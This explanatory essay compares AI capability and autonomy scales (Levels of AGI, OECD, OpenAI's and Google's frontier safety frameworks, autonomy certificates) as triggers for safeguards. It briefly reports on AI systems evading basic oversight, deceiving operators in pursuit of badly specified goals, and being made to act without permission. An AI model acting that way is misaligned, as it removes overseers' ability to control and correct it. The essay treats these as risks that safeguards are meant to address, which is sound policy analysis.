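# Can one AI scale both describe progress and trigger safeguards?

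## The two jobs and what it means for one scale to do both

An AI scale sorts AI systems into ordered levels, usually by how much they can do or how far they act without human direction. People build these scales for two jobs. One is to describe progress, so that researchers, officials and the public have common words for how far the technology has come. The other is to trigger safeguards by requiring a developer whose system reaches a stated point to protect it, restrict it or stop. Both kinds of scale have multiplied since 2023, and some proposals would use a single scale for both jobs. Whether that can work depends on what "a single scale" means, which could be at least three different things.

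### Describing and triggering

A descriptive scale is an ordered set of levels for how capable, general or autonomous an AI system is, with no duty attached. The usual precedent is the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued in 2014. Its summary sheet, *Automated Driving*, calls them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". At level 3, for example, the car does all the driving in some conditions and the human must take over on request, but the level doesn't forbid anyone to sell such a car. The 2018 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, keeps that principle and also lists help with the scope of laws and regulations among the standard's uses. Legislators can therefore use the levels in a law, but they have to write the duties themselves.

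*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) followed the driving precedent with its Levels of AGI, which rank systems by their progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has nine scales of five levels each, for abilities such as language, vision and problem solving. The scales, described in its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, are for policy makers who want to know what AI means for schools and jobs. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD has since matched the scales to occupations and found office and administrative support closest to what current AI can do. A ministry might change a curriculum because of that finding, but nobody has to switch anything off.

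A safeguard trigger is a stated condition under which someone must add safeguards, restrict use or stop. Safeguards include security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model), limits on misuse, monitoring and restricted release. Most triggers in use today are what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability thresholds, which are capabilities set in advance at which a developer or regulator considers extra safety measures necessary.

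Developers are the main users of triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine of those policies. Governments have begun to ask for triggers too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

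Safeguard decisions concern a particular model and can be expensive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical when staff wrote them.

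### What the levels measure, and who decides

General capability is performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, often summarized as one level or score. A dangerous capability is one that could directly enable severe harm, for example by giving someone substantial help with a biological weapon. Testers measure general capability by assembling many varied tasks, whereas Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines dangerous capabilities by starting from the harm. Staff trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause that harm, then identify the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

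How closely dangerous capabilities track general progress is an empirical question, and there are arguments on both sides. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers use tests of mathematics, science and general problem solving because the scores correlate with performance in specialised fields. But the same report cautions that two models can score alike on general tests while one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

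A single score also hides differences between abilities. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the state of the art as of November 2024 at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving. Those ratings are long out of date, but they illustrate the unevenness that any overall level has to either average out or set a rule for.

An autonomy level records how far a system acts without human direction in a given deployment. The deployment matters because the same model can wait for approval at every step in one office and run overnight in another. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do, for use at ExxonMobil. Reviewers there first rate the agent's technical ability, which sets an upper limit on its freedom. They then choose how much freedom to allow within that limit, considering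 the possible damage and whether anyone could undo it.

Every scale with levels needs cut points, the values at which one level ends and the next begins. Educational testing has long used them. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a cut score as a point at or above which scores are "reported, interpreted, or acted upon differently" from those below. Reporting and acting are the two jobs, and under this definition a cut score can do either or both.

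Someone also has to own the scale, which means having the authority to write the definitions, take the measurements, assign levels and act on those levels. One organisation can hold all four roles or share them with others. OpenAI divides the last role internally. An advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Descriptive scales have owners too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the choice of tests, certification and future revision of the Levels of AGI all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

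The last term is the evidence standard, meaning what must be shown, and by whom, before a level is assigned or a trigger counts as met. The OECD's experts assign a level only if a system shows most aspects of it consistently and reliably. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. A model with ambiguous test results therefore stays on the lower level under the OECD's rule but counts as over the threshold under OpenAI's practice. Both conclusions can be correct applications of their own standard.

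### Three senses of "one scale for both"

In the weakest sense, one scale does both jobs if describing progress and triggering safeguards rely on the same measure, such as a score on one set of tests. This leaves open where the thresholds go and who sets them.

Sharing cut points is a stricter requirement. The trigger must sit on a boundary that the descriptive scale already has, so a model enters Level 4 and meets the trigger at the same score. Sharing a classification is stricter still, because one decision, based on one body of evidence, determines both the public label and the duty. Once the assessors classify a model as Level 4, the developer must apply the safeguards, and no further decision is needed.

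A shared classification needs shared cut points, and cut points need a measure, but people can accept a shared measure without agreeing on the cut points or the classification. Body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, is an example from medicine. The World Health Organization classes adults as overweight from 25 and obese from 30. Experts convened by the WHO reviewed how well these cut points fitted Asian populations, and reported in *Appropriate body mass index for Asian populations* (2004) that observed risk began at a BMI of 22 to 25, depending on the population, and high risk at 26 to 31.

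The experts kept the international BMI classification unchanged. They added points on the same scale, at 23, 27.5, 32.5 and 37.5, where public health authorities might act, and proposed methods for each country to define increased risk for its own population. Someone with a BMI of 24 can therefore be in the normal class and also past an action point.

An intermediate position is possible, in which describing progress and triggering safeguards share a cut point but classify models separately. OpenAI sets levels of test performance in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Staff then weigh other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the ability and doubts about the tests, before they decide whether it has. A public body could publish a level based on the score alone, while the developer used the same cut point to start that longer inquiry.

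Keeping the three senses apart helps when reading objections, because some objections apply to only one of them. If a general score tracks hazardous abilities badly, that is a problem for all three. The objection that the people who write the labels should not also decide on the safeguards applies only to the shared classification, so a defender of the common measure can accept it without changing position.

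### Four arrangements

The simplest design builds duties into the scale, so each level's definition includes what the developer must do on reaching it. Some school systems work in much this way, through what NCME's glossary calls accountability systems, which impose rewards or sanctions on schools based on how their students perform. This arrangement shares all three things.

The next possibility is to use two scales, one describing the system and the other listing tiers of safeguards or permissions, with a published table linking the two. The table can be revised without changing the levels. Some tables fix the tier, so that Level 4 always means the strictest one, while others set only a limit. In the framework of Zheng and colleagues, a capability level sets the most freedom an agent may have, and reviewers choose how much to grant within that limit. Morris and colleagues suggest a related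 link, matching test items in an AGI benchmark to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which pair dangerous capabilities with protections.

In a screening arrangement, crossing a threshold on the general measure only obliges someone to look more closely, and only that closer look can trigger safeguards. When Google produces a new version of a model it has already assessed, staff use general benchmark results, among other things, to judge whether they need to repeat the full assessment of dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes a longer sequence, which starts by comparing a new model with one already judged safe. If the new model is broadly weaker, it may need no more testing. If the comparison does not settle the matter, testers check whether the model supplies particular skills that attackers need but now lack, and they may then simulate large parts of an attack with and without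 the model's help.

Finally, the two scales can be unconnected. Each has its own measure, cut points and owner, and a result on one has no formal effect on the other. The OECD's levels and OpenAI's thresholds are roughly in this position today.

An invented model, Larch, illustrates the differences. Larch is at Level 3 on a general scale of five levels because it matches a good professional on most tasks. It is weak at a few things, such as reading complicated diagrams and keeping a months-long project in order. It is also unusually good at the hazardous task of diagnosing why laboratory work with a dangerous virus is failing and telling a novice how to fix it, which it does about as well as a specialist could. A customer can use Larch as an adviser that answers questions while a person carries out every step, or as an agent that works unattended for days with software tools and a purchasing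 account.

Suppose built-in duties begin at Level 4, the conversion table pairs Level 3 with a middle tier of safeguards, and the screening line is at the bottom of Level 3. The last two arrangements use a separate trigger for help with biological weapons, and Larch is skilled enough to meet it.

| Arrangement | Larch's general level | Effect of the hazardous skill | Effect of unattended use |
|---|---|---|---|
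| Built-in duties | Level 3, so no duty yet | None, unless the level definitions mention it | None, unless the level definitions mention it |
| Conversion table | Level 3, so the middle tier | Raises the tier only if the table has an entry for it | Raises the tier only if the table has an entry for it |
| Screening | Level 3, so a closer assessment | Testers find it, and safeguards follow | Testers can take it into account |
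| Unconnected scales | Level 3, with no further effect | Safeguards follow if the trigger's owner tests for it | The trigger's owner decides whether it matters |

The outcomes in these rows depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If the built-in duties start at Level 3, Larch gets its safeguards at once, but so does every other Level 3 model, including those that know nothing about viruses. If the screening line moves up to Level 4, nobody looks at Larch more closely. Unconnected scales have no such line, so the result depends on whether the trigger's owner has the money and access to test Larch in time.

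## What the Levels of AGI framework says about capability, autonomy and risk

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the Levels of AGI to describe progress, but they hoped the levels would also help with risk, so their paper shows how far a descriptive scale can serve that purpose. The paper first appeared in 2023, was published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and was last revised in September 2025. It has two scales, one for capability and one for autonomy, and neither requires anyone to act when a system reaches a given level.

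### The six principles

The team compared nine existing definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, and drew out six principles that any definition should meet.

The first principle of the Levels of AGI framework is that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. That excludes the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a machine that really has a mind, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. The second principle is that a definition should cover both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI because they could take on so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues answer that breadth isn't enough if a system often gets its code or mathematics wrong. The third principle limits the tasks to cognitive ones. A system needn't control a robot, but it does need metacognitive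 skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help.

The fourth principle is "potential, not deployment". A system reaches a level once testers show it can do the tasks, even if no one releases it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which seems to require deploying them first. Under that definition, legal and social obstacles could keep a capable system from counting as AGI, and measuring it would mean accepting the risks of releasing it. Focusing on potential suits a trigger well because a developer could learn a model's level before anyone outside the company had used it.

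Fifth, the tests should resemble things people value in real life, even if those are harder to score than ordinary benchmarks. This conflicts slightly with the fourth principle. The team rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that got the best out of it. A level based on potential can therefore overstate what ordinary users get, though for a safeguard this errs on the side of caution.

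The last principle, modelled on the levels of driving automation, is to define a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. Definitions that would otherwise compete can then be placed along the same path. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition is at the lowest AI level, the one in OpenAI's charter is near the top, and several others are at the Competent level.

### Performance and generality

The capability scale rates AI systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which they reach a given level of performance. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

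| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of toxic comments | Not yet achieved |
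| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested. For example, testers would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in the language. The comparison group therefore changes from task to task, and in a specialised trade the 50th percentile is much harder to reach than the 50th percentile of the whole population.

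A general system's overall level is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform much better on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. They suggest that developers include a model's levels on different tasks in its documentation, so that officials and users can see how much its performance varies.

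The 2025 text still prints those 2023 ratings, which are no guide to current models. It does rename Level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso".

### The missing benchmark

"Levels of AGI" doesn't include a test, so nobody can assign a general level strictly by its definitions. The team didn't propose one because the job is complex and they wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. They leave open which tasks should count, whether any should be compulsory, and whether the people AI systems are compared with may use tools, including AI tools.

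"Levels of AGI" also leaves open what share of the tasks a system must pass. It mentions a 90% rule as an example but doesn't commit to that or any other figure. It suggests that the right share is very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Testers would need to keep adding tasks to the benchmark, and a system that passed most of them, including the new ones, would hold the level for practical purposes. Testers could deny a system the level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't.

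The missing percentage matters more when a level triggers safeguards than when it describes progress. Suppose a model performs at Expert standard on 85% of an agreed set of tasks and at Competent standard on the rest. It is an Expert AGI if the level requires Expert performance on 80% of tasks, and a Competent AGI if it requires 90%. Two research groups could publish different labels and explain the difference in a footnote. A company that had to add costly security at Expert level would need to know which percentage applied before it started training.

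### Six levels of autonomy

The paper's second table describes levels of autonomy, which are ways for people and AI to work together. For each one, Morris and colleagues predict which capability levels would "unlock" it, meaning that people might, or likely would, deploy and adopt it successfully at those levels.

| Autonomy level | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Needs no AI | Needs no AI |
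| 1: AI as a tool | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: AI as a consultant | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an expert | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5: AI as an agent | None listed | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Expert" is a standard of performance on the capability scale, but on the autonomy scale it is a role in which the AI leads the work.

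At Level 0 a person does everything, for example sketching with a pencil or typing in a text editor, so the only risks are existing ones. The framework includes this level because people will sometimes want it however good AI becomes. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people will need cars they can drive themselves when they are learning to drive or when bad weather makes the sensors unreliable.

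At autonomy Level 1, a person keeps full control of a task and uses AI for routine sub-tasks. The examples are search engines, grammar checkers and apps that translate signs. People may lose skills by relying too much on such tools, and the tools may disrupt established industries.

A Level 2 system takes on a substantial role, but only when someone calls on it, for example to summarise a set of documents or generate code. The level also includes sophisticated recommender systems that supply most of what a person watches or listens to, which probably explains why the example risks include radicalisation and targeted manipulation as well as over-trust.

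At Level 3, the person and the AI are equal partners who coordinate goals and tasks as they go. A chess player might train against a program and analyse its play, or someone might chat with an AI-generated character for entertainment. One listed risk is that people may treat the system as a person and form one-sided relationships with it. The other is rapid societal change.

At autonomy Level 4, the AI drives the work while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some sub-tasks. An example is using AI for scientific discovery, such as predicting how proteins fold. Morris and colleagues list the risks at this level as mass job losses, a society-wide loss of purpose ("ennui") and a decline in people's sense that humans are exceptional.

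Level 5 is full autonomy, with an AI-powered personal assistant as the example. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" marked this level as not yet unlocked. The example risks at this level are misalignment, where a system pursues goals that people didn't intend, and concentration of power.

Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to fill the same role. For example, an Expert Narrow AI is likely to be used as a consultant, but so is an Emerging AGI, which has a lower performance level. This is again because performance varies across tasks. An Emerging AGI may already be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can use it as a consultant for those.

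### Why unlocking is not determining

A higher capability level makes more roles possible for an AI system but doesn't determine which one people choose. Designers and users may give a system less autonomy than it could handle because the task calls for it or because the risks are too high. Morris and colleagues point out that a developer might build an AGI and never deploy it autonomously, or might allow it different amounts of autonomy in different settings.

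The framework also doesn't stop anyone from giving a weak system full autonomy, because "unlocked" is only a forecast that a level of autonomy would succeed. Such a deployment would probably go badly, and a regulator might want a trigger precisely to prevent it. Unlike the ExxonMobil framework, the Levels of AGI framework makes nobody responsible for enforcing an upper limit.

This is why the team thinks looking at capability and interaction design together gives a better assessment of risk than looking at capability alone. The interface, task, setting and user all affect what can go wrong. When Larch, the invented model from the previous section, works as a consultant, the main worry is that someone trusts a bad answer. If it runs as an unattended agent, it may order the wrong materials before anyone checks.

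The argument is persuasive for deployments that the developer or customer controls, although it rests on examples rather than incident data. It is less persuasive when a model's weights are stolen, because the thief can choose any interface and any level of autonomy, and can remove protections that came with the model. The model's capabilities therefore matter more than its owner's chosen use when deciding how to secure the weights.

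Morris and colleagues say their definition of an agent at Autonomy Level 5 also implicitly assumes that the system can act in line with human intentions without continuous oversight and can judge when to consult people. A benchmark could test judgment about when to consult people as a metacognitive skill. But a system could match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on every task and still tend to pursue the wrong goal, so an Exceptional rating wouldn't by itself establish that full autonomy was safe.

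### How far the paper goes towards triggers

Morris and colleagues expect shared definitions to help people assess and mitigate risks, and to help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria. They also intend each level to come with its own metrics, a list of the risks it introduces and the resulting changes in how people work with AI.

According to *Levels of AGI*, most harm below the Expert AGI level will probably come from what people do with AI, whether by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, economic disruption and job losses become likely as machines become able to replace workers in more industries. The paper links many concerns about existential risk to the top two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If AI moves through the levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can adapt, the first country to reach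 superintelligence could gain a large military and political advantage.

The framework's most concrete step towards a trigger is its discussion of tests for dangerous capabilities. The team says there is controversy over whether an AGI benchmark should include skills such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry. They lean towards including them because most of these skills also have good uses, and would run the tests in a sandbox, a closed environment where the system can't affect anything outside. They acknowledge that a public benchmark could help malicious people train systems to be better at these skills.

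"Levels of AGI" suggests matching some items in an AGI benchmark to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, so testers would need to run the benchmark only once. The full results would place the model on the AGI scale, while the matched items would indicate which of Anthropic's levels it had reached and so which protections it needed. The level numbers on the two scales did not already match, since the best models of 2023 were Level 1 on the AGI scale and Level 2 on Anthropic's.

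But the paper doesn't require any action when a system reaches a level. It names no safeguards and doesn't say how likely or severe a listed risk must be before someone should act. The team says researchers still need to analyze the risks at each level more fully, and calls this step critical.

### Could the levels do both jobs?

These passages offer a respectable case for using the Levels of AGI both to describe progress and to trigger safeguards. The team always meant the levels to inform risk assessment. Testers can assign a level before release, when many safeguards have to be ready. The gaps in the benchmark are unfinished work rather than objections in principle, and a benchmark that keeps changing can cover new hazards as people discover them. On this reading, the remaining step is for regulators to write a duty for each level, as legislators can for the levels of driving automation.

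The main difficulty with using a general level to trigger safeguards is that it reflects performance on most tasks, so a few hazardous capabilities barely affect it. Suppose the finished benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 20 of them matched to AI Safety Levels, and a system must pass 900 at Competent standard to be a Competent AGI. Those 20 tasks can change the total by at most two percentage points. A model that passes 910 tasks but none of the 20 becomes a Competent AGI, while one that passes 880, including all 20, remains an Emerging AGI. Safeguards that begin at Competent would then apply only to the first model, although the second is the one with hazardous capabilities.

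Weighting the hazardous tasks more heavily would make the level a better trigger but a worse description, because it would no longer show what a system can do on most tasks. Giving those tasks their own pass mark avoids this problem and keeps the shared test, but the duty then depends on the 20 items rather than the AGI level.

Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety. They give the example of a system that gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. An overall level reflects how many skills a system has acquired but doesn't show their order. Not all risks grow with capability either, since the team expects an Expert AGI to make fewer of the simple mistakes that lower-level systems make. Stockfish, a narrow system, is rated Superhuman because no person can beat it at chess, yet it is hard to think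 of a safeguard it needs.

The paper therefore supports using the same measure to describe progress and to help decide when safeguards are needed. It gives much less support to using the same classification for both, with a system's level alone determining which safeguards are required. Reaching Exceptional AGI could still be a sensible reason for a company to prepare, because many of the risks that worry the team are concentrated at that level.

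### What Google DeepMind did next

Google DeepMind's April 2025 technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, takes Exceptional AGI as its scope. The level describes the sort of system the researchers are planning for, and nobody's duties change when a model reaches it. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) introduced the paper to a general audience in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, where they presented the Levels of AGI as earlier work on classifying systems, assessing risks and gauging progress. Their plan covers misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, with most attention to the first two. They refer readers to the Frontier Safety Framework for how the company assesses dangerous capabilities.

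*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) continues the descriptive work, with contributions from three members of the original team, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

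Testers would give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The result is a profile with ten scores. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private so that the answers can't appear in a system's training data. They also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. Private tests would also reduce the worry about malicious people training on a public benchmark.

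A profile shows the unevenness that a single level hides, but it doesn't convert directly into the older levels because the two compare systems with different groups of people. The profile's human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the Levels of AGI use people who already have the relevant skill. Beating 99% of the broader group at a specialised task is much easier than beating 99% of specialists.

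The new framework is also further from being a trigger for safeguards. Burnell and colleagues do not fully cover a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do, though they call these critical for deployment decisions. Their framework therefore doesn't test the assumption about alignment behind Autonomy Level 5 either. They add that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it. Existing benchmarks also have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the group was still building new ones with academic researchers in March 2026.

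### Critical Capability Levels

The duties are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google organises around Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The framework has five critical levels and two tracked ones, each defined within a domain of harm.

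| Domain | Threshold | Condition | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked | Help for attackers with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None specified |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Critical | Help for the same attackers adds expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
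| Cyber | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | The model can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | Tracked | The model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |
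| AI research and misalignment | Critical: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research and misalignment | Critical: automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |

The security levels come from a scale that RAND, a research organisation, developed for protecting model weights. Google added Level 2+, which covers insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

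When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google releases it outside the company only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Staff must support that judgement with a safety case, a documented argument that the protections have reduced the risk enough. A tracked level needs a risk assessment but no safety case. For the AI research domain, the same review also covers high-risk uses inside the company. The security levels in the table are recommendations, and Google may decide that a lower level is adequate, for example if it matches what others apply to similar models.

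None of the conditions refers to an AGI level. For the misuse conditions, Google instead asks how much a model adds to expected harm relative to a world without generative AI. A model at the 50th percentile of skilled virologists would rate only as Competent at virology on the AGI scale, but it could greatly help an attacker with no training.

The automation threshold most resembles the Levels of AGI because it compares a model with skilled people at their jobs. That comparison works as a trigger because the danger comes from the model doing the job. Someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could use it to build far more capable ones. The acceleration threshold breaks the framework's rule of "potential, not deployment", since a model meets it only after people have used it and progress has sped up.

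Some of the recommendations also consider trade-offs that aren't needed to describe capability. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks. It still recommends only Level 2+ in that domain, because automated defences may limit the damage and stronger security would slow innovation.

*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists autonomy as a separate domain in the framework's first version, from May 2024. Version 3.1 has no separate autonomy domain and covers loss of human control under AI research and misalignment.

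Google DeepMind dates version 3.1 to 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest edition five months later, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both critical and tracked levels in each domain. Staff found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but they did find that parts of the process were becoming automated, with people still involved.

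## Attaching obligations to levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as something people choose, within the limits of what an AI system can do. Several later proposals go further, using the chosen level to decide, or help decide, which protections the system needs. This is appealing in practice because a hospital can tell whether a nurse checks each of a model's suggestions before acting on it, even though it can't easily tell how close the model is to general intelligence.

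### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent here is software that uses AI models to take actions, such as clicking buttons on a web page. The paper names each level after the user's role.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | How the user controls the agent |
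|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions, with help on request | Nothing happens unless the user asks for it or approves it |
| 2: Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the agent | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3: Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
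| 4: Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | Approves, rejects or supplies a password |
| 5: Observer | Watches a log of what the agent does | Has only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, to show that the level is a design choice. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy. At Level 1, the user finds the reports and data while the agent suggests search terms and bits of code. At Level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, revises it after comments and checks its references with the user. At Level 5, the agent chooses the questions, analyses the data and delivers a finished report.

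A capable agent can therefore have a low level of autonomy, and a simple agent can have a high one. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but processes calculations all day without supervision.

Other scales use similar words differently. In the Levels of AGI, a consultant is an AI that advises a person, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a person who advises an AI. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes abilities such as memory, planning and reflection in its five autonomy levels and reserves the top level for agents aligned with human values. That scale has no obvious place for a fully independent agent with bad goals, the kind a regulator would worry about most. Any rule for "Level 3 agents" would have to name the scale it uses.

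### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose applying their levels through autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer would be a third party, and could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

To apply, the developer gives the issuer private access to a working agent and submits an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer then runs its own private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for changes to the agent or the case. If the developer later adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate may no longer hold and the developer has to renew it. Minor updates could go through a faster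 review.

The certificate limits only autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that agents certified for Levels 4 and 5 might face stricter tests of their long-term planning, while developers of Level 2 and 3 agents might focus on how the agent decides when to ask for help. They don't list required safeguards for each level, so a regulator would have to write them.

An agent's level of autonomy is hard to measure. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen pass mark, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise, a standby user starts approving or rejecting its actions, as at Level 4, then offers advice, and keeps adding help until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

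This procedure could give perverse results if duties depended on it. Suppose the pass mark is 90%. One agent succeeds on 95% of tasks alone and is rated Level 5. Another succeeds on 70% alone, but on 90% when a user approves its actions, so it is rated Level 4. The less reliable agent would then perhaps get lighter duties, even if nothing in its design stops someone from leaving it to run alone. Feng and colleagues present the evaluation as an early idea. An issuer would also need to test whether the agent can be made to act without permission.

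### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the strictest possible obligation, a ban, to the top level of its own scale. The scale ranks systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model picks between two paths, chooses which tool to use, and decides which steps to run and when to stop. At the top, it writes new code and runs it.

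Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research. They sorted them under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how giving up human control would affect each one. Some risks exist at every level because they come from the underlying model, which can be wrong even when it only prints text. More autonomy makes many of these risks worse. An inaccurate model that chooses tools may choose the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent one error can lead to others. For values such as efficiency, both the benefits and the risks grow with autonomy.

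Mitchell and colleagues make their clearest argument for a line below the top level when they discuss security. At the lower levels, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open security holes that the developers never foresaw. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset this risk. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

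They acknowledge that some people want AI to have full autonomy, either to understand human intelligence or because they expect AGI to need it. They respond that people should keep some control over AGI too.

Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't measure how often agents cause harm at each level. This makes it plausible that risk rises with autonomy, but doesn't show how much risk each step adds. The scope of the ban also depends heavily on how they define fully autonomous agents, which is as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so the ban covers ordinary programming tools unless a sandbox or a list of permissions counts as a predefined constraint, in which case it exempts most of them.

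Feng and colleagues are less strict. They think developers may be justified in building Level 5 agents for closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. They also see a case for Level 5 when human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse, for instance because the material is too complex for people to follow.

### Autonomy as one factor among several

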